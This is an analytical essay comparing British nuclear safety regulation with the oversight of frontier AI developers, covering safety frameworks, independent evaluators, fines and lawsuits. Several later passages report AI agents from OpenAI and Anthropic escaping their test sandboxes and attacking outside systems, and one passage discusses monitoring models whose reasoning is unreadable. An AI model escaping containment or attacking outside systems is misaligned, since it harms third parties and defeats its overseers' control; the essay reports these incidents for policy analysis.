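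The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the rewrite on the grounds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The defence is a fair reading of the old text, but it means that the promise to pause was always weaker than it sounded.

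OpenAI had added its own clause about competitors ten months earlier. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported the company's statement that it might change its requirements if another laboratory released a high-risk system without similar protections. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause responds to a real problem, but if several developers have one, a single careless release could give all of them a reason to lower their standards.

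Developers also now revise their policies routinely. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. Some of Anthropic's changes made the policy stricter. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

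### The safest text for the company

Three American states legally require AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. This gives developers a reason to write less in them, because every precise sentence is one they can breach.

A hypothetical developer receives 200 reports a year of tricks that defeat its biological weapons filter, and fixes 95% of them within 24 hours. If its framework promises fixes "within 24 hours", it can expect ten breaches a year, but if the framework promises them "promptly", it can expect few or none. The public is equally safe in both cases, so a competent lawyer would recommend "promptly". The lawyer might also accept "within 14 days", but that would give engineers less reason to hurry.

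Some of Anthropic's most measurable promises are outside its main commitments, among goals that its policy describes as "not hard commitments". In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The goal had a deadline, a point of comparison and a published result, but Anthropic graded the result itself.

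Another precise promise followed on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). He also announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The duty under California law to follow the framework would not apply to the waiting period unless Anthropic also put it in the framework. Amodei says he hopes to formalise these steps over time.

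An incentive to avoid liability would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that companies keep precise promises out of their legal documents for that reason. OpenAI (2026) presents its legal framework as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, and the two documents define catastrophic risk differently. A company might also prefer informal goals because it is unsure it can meet them.

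### Reputation and comparison

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that reputation has the opposite effect. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract talented staff and customers, so rivals copy those practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that almost every time a few recruits have done so, those companies have become much more interested in the practice.

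This account comes from an interested party, who names no rival that changed its policy. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and he wrote the essay to propose legislation. Concern for its reputation did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, although that was probably the best-known commitment in any framework.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is better evidence for Amodei's view. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. This threshold was in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, so no statute required the pause. By 18 August the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It is hard to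 know how much the threshold contributed to the pause, because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and the company cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

Outsiders can increase the reputational pressure on companies by comparing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This detail can expose omissions that a general ranking would hide, and a legislator can ask why one company lacks a commitment that another has made. But the assessment grades what companies have written, and a developer can write a good framework and then neglect it. A company may also add a precise promise to improve its grade,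 which increases its legal risk if the promise goes into its legal framework.

METR's review went further because METR saw private evidence about Anthropic's models. But it covered only one section of one company's report. Anthropic also had the right to redact private information, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

### Required topics and approved passages

A law can also list the topics a framework must cover, as the American state laws and the EU Code do. This can stop a company from ignoring a risk, but it doesn't make the company promise much about that risk. For example, OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which is not one of the three categories that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

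ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an American advocacy group, suggests standards that include minimum safety measures. It also proposes letting a federal agency update which elements a framework must report. Minimum measures would address the incentive to promise little, since a company could no longer comply by promising less than the minimum.

A regulator could instead approve selected passages and bar a company from changing them without consent, as ONR can. No frontier AI regulator has used such a power, so the evidence is indirect. If a regulator had approved Anthropic's first policy in 2023, the company would have needed permission to drop its promise to pause. But approval might also have preserved the three-month deadline that led to rushed tests. Anthropic's objection to pausing alone would carry less weight if the regulator required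 the same commitment from every leading developer, though the objection would still apply to developers in other countries.

The companies might accept more of this than their frameworks suggest. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue certain frontier training runs. Amodei wants legislation to include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. But approval alone would not make a vague passage precise. A company that expected the regulator to freeze its wording would have even more reason to use vague words such as "appropriate", so the regulator would have to reject them in the first draft.

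## How much depends on the regulator's own judgment?

The licence requires only "adequate arrangements", and Parliament has never voted on details such as how many standby pumps a spent fuel pond needs or how often control room staff should retrain. In practice, an inspector decides whether what the licensee proposes, such as two pumps, is enough.

Some of these decisions are technical, such as how often a pump is likely to fail. How much risk the neighbours should bear is a political question, and Fingleton argues that ministers should answer it. He found that they had not done so clearly, so regulators had decided for themselves. In 2006, for example, the nuclear regulator tightened some of its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Fingleton wants ministers to define tolerable risk for the whole sector and to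 direct ONR to accept any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level unless it has strong and compelling reasons not to.

Inspectors would still have to judge individual cases. To do that well, they need to understand the technology, see what the company is really doing, treat similar companies alike, and be free to give an answer the company dislikes. The British nuclear inspectorate has had more than 60 years to develop these abilities, and some of its decisions still go wrong.

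### The 30 cm lift limit

The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor was already a proven design when Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy entered it for Britain's generic design assessment, a voluntary process in which regulators examine a reactor design independently of any particular site. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, high in the reactor building, as is standard for boiling water reactors. A crane therefore has to lower used fuel a long way to remove it from the building, and might drop it.

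Hitachi-GE cited experience in other countries to argue that the risk was already as low as reasonably practicable. Some ONR inspectors disagreed. They treated the 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurised water reactor, as relevant good practice for the new design too. A low lift is safer where the building allows it, because a load does far less damage falling 30 cm than falling several storeys. But the two reactors are fundamentally different, and a crane cannot stay within 30 cm of the floor while it lowers a load from an upper storey.

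An inspector suggested alternatives, including dual lifting systems, ramps and major changes to the building. One ramp would have needed a structure 230 m long, which Fingleton said would in effect have meant redesigning the entire site. He judged the alternatives grossly disproportionate and found that some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a dispute that took a lot of time and money.

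Fingleton describes the case briefly, with no figures for the delay or the cost and no account from the inspectors. The inspectors were right to ask about dropped loads, but they mistakenly treated the answer for one plant as the standard for a plant built differently.

A prescriptive code could have produced a worse result. If regulations had applied Sizewell B's limit to every reactor, Hitachi-GE's design would have been illegal until somebody amended them, however good the company's argument. But the company would at least have known about the limit before it started.

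An AI inspector could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one developer monitors its model by reading the reasoning the model writes out before answering, and an inspector comes to regard this as good practice. A rival's model does most of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read, so the rival relies on strict limits on what the model can access. If the inspector demands readable reasoning from the rival, the inspector might be forcing a pointless redesign, or might be right that the rival's model is more dangerous. The inspector would have to understand both models well to know which.

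### "Not good enough"

Fingleton also found that regulators were too often willing to say "not good enough" but not to say what would be good enough, because they saw that as the licensee's job. A sound reason for this reluctance is that an inspector who specifies the solution becomes partly responsible for it and may find it harder to criticise later.

But if the regulator only says no, the licensee has to guess what would be accepted, and the safest guess is usually expensive. During the same design assessment, Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency filters to two ventilation systems. Fingleton puts the benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters avoided a dose of 0.0001 mSv, about 1/800 of what a passenger receives on one transatlantic flight.

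Decisions can also change with the people who make them. At the Winfrith site, contractors had spent four years removing asbestos from an old reactor when a change of regulators led to the withdrawal of their approved work plan. The site's operator had to obtain an additional asbestos licence, although its contractor already held one and the work did not change. The 12-month delay cost around £4 million, and postponing the next phase added £4.5 million. This happened under asbestos law, which is more prescriptive than a nuclear site licence, so detailed rules don't guarantee consistent decisions either.

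Licensees can challenge inspectors' decisions within ONR and appeal some of them, but they seldom appeal. Arguing can help, as when the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by pressing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility. Fingleton recommends that ONR appoint someone outside the inspection team to challenge overcautious decisions on important projects. He would send novel or contentious cases to a new five-member commission chaired by the chief nuclear inspector.

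Nuclear licensees tend to give way to their inspectors, but an AI regulator might have the opposite problem. A frontier developer in a hurry, with more money and better information than the regulator, would have strong reasons to argue. The regulator's inspectors would need enough expertise to know when the company was wrong.

### Staff, money and powers

ONR employs over 600 people, including many highly qualified inspectors, and recovers about 95% of its costs from the companies it regulates. BEIS's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), a review by the then business and energy department, found that people in Britain and abroad saw ONR as a strong example of principles-based regulation and respected its technical ability. Even so, Fingleton found too few experienced people to deliver and regulate Britain's planned nuclear programmes. He links the shortage to overcautious decisions, since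 people without expertise rely on written guidance. Some nuclear regulators also give much of their assessment work to consultants, which weakens their own scrutiny.

No AI authority has ONR's combination of staff and powers:

| Body | Staff and funding | Powers over a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| ONR, for comparison | Over 600 staff; about 95% of costs from licensees | Over nuclear licensees: grants licences, inspects, approves documents, orders shutdowns |
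| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025; public money | None; tests models that developers choose to share |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, for the whole AI Act; public money | The Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and have them recalled |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 created no separate inspectorate | Receives incident reports and risk summaries; only the attorney general can sue |
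| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts work under the RAISE Act in January 2027; developers share the cost | Registers developers and makes rules; only the attorney general can sue over a framework |

The staff totals are only roughly comparable. ONR's total includes support staff, and ONR covers dozens of sites, while an AI regulator might deal with five or ten companies. The EU figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, many of whom work on parts of the Act unrelated to frontier models.

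The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department and describes its work as research. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service. Leading developers pay experienced researchers far more, often partly in shares.

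More money will not give the institute legal powers. At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, though a lawyer told Breese that this overstated the legal position. Either way, copyright law does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a model is safe.

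### What developers know and officials do not

Even skilled evaluators are of little use without access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but companies had always given it access voluntarily, so it had no legal right to object. The administration reversed its request about two weeks later, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). A British licensing law could create a right to test models, but an American company might then face conflicting instructions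 from two governments.

By October the American government was operating what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, under an unpublished framework. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. ONR's inspectors also have wide discretion, but anyone can read the 225 pages of principles behind their decisions. Hitachi-GE could argue with the inspectors about what relevant good practice meant. A developer that has not seen the standard can't tell whether an official has applied it correctly, and outsiders can't tell whether competing developers were treated the same way.

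Extensive access helps an expert but may not lead to a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. A nuclear inspector who doubts a pump's reliability can ask for test records, but nobody at Anthropic had equivalent records of the company's own acceleration.

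### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Governments and developers have tried to get the missing expertise from outside. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year and publish the auditor's report. If these audits work like financial ones, the developer will choose and pay the auditor. An auditor that depends on a few very large clients can't easily afford to lose one. The auditor's task will also be narrower than an ONR inspector's, because it can report that a developer broke its promises but has no legal standard for judging whether those promises were good enough.

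Anthropic has gone further without a law requiring it to, and in October 2026 began giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Its requirements for evaluators include having expertise in testing frontier models and holding no shares in the company they assess.

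Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require the removal of some sensitive information.

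That right can cover important evidence. In the assessment of AI research that METR published three weeks later, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. The public is in much the same position over nuclear security, where inspectors can't publish a site's weaknesses.

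OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI systems. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. Having four assessors makes the company less reliant on one organisation's methods, but a risk could fall between their scopes, such as a security weakness that matters only because of how a model behaves.

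| Arrangement | Who publishes | What the developer can withhold | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Probably trade secrets and security details | No, as long as the Act applies to it |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Some sensitive information; METR may disclose that it is missing | Yes |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Each assessor | Confidential information; it can also request a delay | Yes, once the agreements allow |

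Unlike all of these outsiders, an ONR inspector has the power to act on a finding. If an inspector concludes that a reactor is too dangerous to keep running, ONR can order the licensee to shut it down. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to train further, it could publish that conclusion and hope that Anthropic, a customer or a government responded.

### Licence fees

A government could instead hire the experts itself and charge the developers, as Britain does with nuclear licensees. A hypothetical regulator with 200 specialists, at an average annual cost of £250,000 each including offices and computing, would cost £50 million a year, or £10 million for each of five developers. That fee would be small for companies that spend billions on computing, and the regulator could pay its staff more than the civil service usually does.

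The regulator would lose a fifth of its income if one of the five developers that fund it stopped operating in the country. Its managers would know this whenever they considered a decision that might drive a company away. A law could reduce this pressure by requiring the remaining developers or the Treasury to cover the shortfall.

Another limit on ONR's fees matters more for AI. The fees can cover research and staff training only when these are directly linked to technologies that ONR already regulates. A nuclear regulator usually has years of warning before a new type of reactor arrives. An AI regulator under the same restriction could not charge for studying a training method until a developer was using it, and by then its inspectors might need to know whether the method was safe. Taxpayers would have to fund any earlier study.

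### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery if inspectors hope to work for the companies later, rely on them for information, or spend so much time with their staff that they come to see problems the same way.

An open-ended standard makes an inspector's favouritism harder to detect. If a rule requires 12 tests and a friendly inspector accepts 11, anyone who sees the file can spot the favour. If the law requires only "adequate" testing, the inspector can call 11 tests adequate, and an honest colleague might have made the same judgement.

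ONR's structure offers some protection. It is a public corporation, and ministers are accountable for its performance but not responsible for its regulatory decisions. It reports to the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no nuclear programme to promote. In 2022, BEIS thought this separation still worked well. Many people told Fingleton's taskforce that the arrangement was an anomaly and weakened accountability, because the department has no other interest in nuclear regulation. But Fingleton found no clearly better home for ONR and made no recommendation.

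The AI Security Institute has no such separation, because its parent department also promotes the British AI industry. The Department of Energy combined the same roles in the North Sea before Piper Alpha. The government is also accepting help from companies it may one day regulate. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, compared with the £100 million of public money that HM Treasury announced for it. The lab will look for biological threats and will not regulate developers, so this is not evidence of regulatory capture. But a company that dislikes a new law can withdraw a gift, which it could not do with a compulsory licence fee.

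SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors represent a government.

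METR's conduct since then counts against the strongest version of this criticism. In November it published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would have been unlikely to do. But METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so we have not yet seen the harder case, in which an evaluator tells Anthropic to stop. The point about authority applies even if METR's staff are honest.

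### Fixed rules need experts too

Supporters of goal-setting can reply that prescriptive rules also require judgement. Whoever chooses the number of tests, the compute threshold or the height of a lift needs much the same knowledge as an inspector. Companies can also capture the drafting of rules, as Woolfson argued the offshore industry had done. A weak rule then benefits every company until somebody changes it, while a captured inspector usually affects only one or two.

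However, drafting a rule takes up experts' time for only a limited period. In a hypothetical example, ten experts spend a year writing a testing standard. If the standard stays useful for ten years, it needs an average of one expert a year, and ordinary inspectors can check compliance from a list. A goal-setting regime might need 30 experts permanently to judge each developer's methods. A country that cannot recruit 30 is better off with the rule. But if new models make the standard obsolete every year, the ten experts have to keep rewriting it, and the rule needs a third as many experts as the goal-setting regime, up from a thirtieth.

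Rule-writing is also public more often than inspection is. Officials usually publish a draft, and universities, unions and rival companies can object before it becomes law. An inspector judging a developer's security plan can't publish it for comment without helping thieves. Outsiders could still raise some of their objections earlier, when the regulator consults on the principles its inspectors will use, as ONR did in the summer of 2026.

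## Can a vague duty be enforced against a rich AI developer?

An inspector's view that a company's arrangements are inadequate matters only if somebody can make the company act on it. In Britain, ONR can often force a company to act without going to court. When it does prosecute, the accused may have to prove that it did enough. Laws on frontier AI have no close equivalent, and the American states that sued OpenAI in 2026 relied on much older laws.

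### Notices before harm

Inspectors under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 can issue two kinds of notice, and ONR's inspectors can issue both. An inspector who believes a company is breaking the law can issue an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for putting the breach right. A prohibition notice stops an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury, immediately if necessary, and the inspector does not have to identify a breach first. Ignoring either notice is an offence.

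A notice makes a vague duty specific for one company. "Adequate arrangements" to protect a model's weights could mean many things, but a notice could order a developer to cut the number of engineers with copies from 200 to 20 by 1 March. The developer would know what the inspector wanted and could dispute it before any fine. An appeal to a tribunal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

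Inspectors are sometimes wrong. In 2013 one issued a prohibition notice on a Chevron platform in the North Sea after deciding that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it passed the British Standard for strength. Chevron won in 2018, when the UK Supreme Court ruled that a tribunal could take such later evidence into account. An AI developer could appeal in the same way, but few tests of a model would settle a dispute as clearly as a strength test on a stairway.

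### Who has to prove what

Prosecutors can also act before an accident happens. Under the 1974 Act, a company commits an offence by exposing people to a risk that it could reasonably have prevented. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction over legionella bacteria in a London cooling tower, although the prosecution had not proved that anyone had inhaled the bacteria.

Section 40 of the Act helps the prosecutor with the hardest part of the case when a duty requires a company to do something "so far as is reasonably practicable". Once the prosecution has shown that the company exposed people to a real risk, the company must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In a 2008 case about a farm worker who died when a dumper truck overturned, the House of Lords confirmed that prosecutors do not have to identify the precaution the employer should have taken.

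Suppose that, after hearing the experts, a jury thinks it 60% likely that a developer could reasonably have done more. If the prosecutor had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, the jury would acquit. But under section 40 the developer has to show that it probably did everything reasonably practicable. The jury thinks that only 40% likely, so it would convict.

In 2002 the Court of Appeal held that requiring an employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more is compatible with the presumption of innocence. The court reasoned that an employer chooses to enter a regulated business and knows better than the prosecutor which precautions it considered and what they would have cost. Both reasons apply strongly to AI developers, who hold nearly all the records of how they trained and tested their models.

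However, section 40 covers only duties that refer to what is practicable. Most nuclear licence conditions require "adequate" arrangements, so a prosecutor alleging a breach would have to prove that the arrangements were inadequate. ONR can often charge the company under the general duty instead. Anyone drafting a British AI law would need to choose carefully between "practicable" and "adequate", because "adequate" would leave the burden of proof with the regulator unless the law said otherwise.

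### The Sellafield prosecution

In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500, plus about £53,000 in costs, after ONR prosecuted it over cyber-security failings between 2019 and 2023. The company pleaded guilty to three offences. It had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its computer network and had failed to arrange annual security checks of its systems. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

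ONR brought this case under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, not under the site licence or the 1974 Act. The regulations require a site to have an ONR-approved security plan and to follow it. Sellafield promised annual checks in its plan, but they did not happen. The case therefore shows that a regulator can enforce a company's own written promises once the regulator has approved them. It is weaker evidence that a regulator can win an argument about what "adequate" means.

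An earlier case is better evidence on whether a vague duty can be enforced. In 2018 a court fined the Atomic Weapons Establishment £1 million under the general duty to protect employees, after an electrical flash burned a worker's arm. But the company pleaded guilty, as Sellafield did, so ONR did not have to go before a jury to defend its view of what was reasonably practicable.

Sellafield's fine came to less than 0.02% of the more than £2 billion it spends each year. Nearly all of that is public money, so taxpayers in effect paid the fine. British courts can impose unlimited fines for health and safety offences, but the suggested range in sentencing guidelines for the worst offences by large companies is £2.6 million to £10 million. Courts can go higher for very large companies.

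### What "reasonably practicable" means

The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), arose after part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. His widow sued, and the board replied that it could not afford to prop up every road in every mine. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because some roads were more likely to collapse than others, and the board had to show that propping up this one would have been unreasonable. Lord Justice Asquith's judgment introduced the test of gross disproportion.

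The word "grossly" appears in Asquith's judgment but not in the statutes. Sixty years later the Supreme Court considered the phrase again in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a claim by textile workers for hearing damage. Lord Mance wrote that the gross disproportion test was "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the law simply requires an employer to do what is reasonably practicable. Despite his remark, ONR still uses gross disproportion in its guidance.

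The decision may matter more for AI than the remark. An official code of practice from 1972 set 90 decibels as the level at which employers should act, and the claimant had worked in slightly less noise. The judges held, by three votes to two, that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, even though noise below that level could also damage hearing. A code of practice makes a vague duty easier to enforce, but it also gives companies a defence when the code is out of date. The trial judge had found that two large employers knew more about the risk than others and should have acted sooner. On that reasoning, a leading AI developer could not easily defend itself by citing a code that its own researchers knew was out of date.

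Recommendation 8 of the Nuclear Regulatory Review would put Lord Mance's view into law. It proposes regulations requiring companies to do "what is proportionate", considering the level of risk from several angles, instead of everything short of gross disproportion. Nail discloses that his law firm, Burges Salmon, had lobbied for a test that was the same in substance.

The government accepted this recommendation with the other 46 in March 2026. It also promised a Proportionality Action Plan to "reset" the sector's approach to risk, but 39 Essex Chambers listed the plan in August among the changes still to come. Accepting a recommendation does not change the law, so the courts will apply the existing cases until regulations replace them.

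The change would matter most where nobody can measure the risk well, because the margin in the existing test allows for error in the estimates. Under a plain proportionality test, a developer could escape liability by persuading a court that a precaution's cost was slightly higher than its benefit. If section 40 applied, the developer would still have to prove this, but a rich company can afford many expert witnesses.

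Fingleton sees the opposite danger, excessive caution. In his covering letter to the prime minister, he blames this caution in the nuclear sector first on a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". A company that must prove it did everything reasonable, when nobody has defined "reasonable", may add safeguards mainly to protect itself in court.

### Fines against $50 billion of revenue

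A developer that breaks its duties under California's SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). In December 2026 Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore:

$1 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.00002, or 0.002% of yearly revenue

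OpenAI takes in that much in about ten minutes. For someone earning £40,000 a year, the equivalent fine would be 80p.

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. On turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Act uses the previous financial year's turnover, so the actual limit would be lower for a company growing as fast as OpenAI.

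Whether a fine deters a company also depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model a month early, and it sees a one-in-five chance that a regulator will discover this and win in court. A $1 million fine would have an expected cost of $200,000, which the developer could ignore. A $1.5 billion fine would have an expected cost of $300 million, still less than the gain. The larger fine would deter this developer only if the developer put the chance of punishment above one in three.

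The chance of being caught may be low under SB 53. ARI says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A penalty can still hurt a company's reputation, and penalties for several violations can add up. But the maximum penalty for each of 100 violations would cost OpenAI a total of only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

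### An early dispute over SB 53

The first public accusation under the new law came in February 2026, within six weeks of its taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had classed the model as a high cyber-security risk. The Midas Project said that this rating required special safeguards to stop the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have used them.

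OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods. It had set out this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model, and called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

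This kind of case should have been easy, since the only question under SB 53 is whether a company followed its own document. But the answer depended on what the company had meant by one of its own sentences. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they tend to interpret an unclear penal law in favour of the accused. SB 53 makes a company's text enforceable by penalty, so each side could argue for the rule that favours it. California could settle this by stating in the law that unclear text will be interpreted against the developer that wrote it.

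The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after agents it was testing escaped and attacked outside systems. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds: the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers conduct harming the community at large. It does not list SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly.

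SB 53's reporting requirement did not cover the OpenAI incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report safety incidents to the state only if they injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. State officials agreed that the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the legislature to extend the law to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

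The new law's precise definition did not cover the incident, but the attorney general could bring claims under two vague older laws. He may not win. On the nuisance claim, he has to persuade a court that testing software on a company's own computers can be a public nuisance. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. The claim that it misled the public may be easier to prove, because a court can compare what the company said with what it did.

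The attorney general also had trouble getting evidence. His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The complaint alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A British safety inspector can enter a workplace, take documents and require people to answer questions, and obstructing the inspector is an offence. Those powers matter in an AI case because the developer's own logs may be the only record of what happened.

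The penalties would be small. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total depends on what counts as one violation:

- If it is each of the more than 80 times that OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the penalty would be a little over $200,000.
- If it is each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the largest attack, the penalty would be $44 million, or about 0.09% of a year's revenue.

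The state also wants a court order to stop the alleged nuisance, and that order could cost OpenAI far more if it restricted how the company tests its models. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Other states have taken similar action. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in August over the same attack. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, on grounds including consumer protection law, negligence and public nuisance. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation and has named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-defendant.

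### The European Commission's research problem

In October 2026, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after agents from both companies had broken out of tests and attacked outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, though officially it was still assessing the replies. The investigations would be the first major test of the AI Act's duties on frontier developers.

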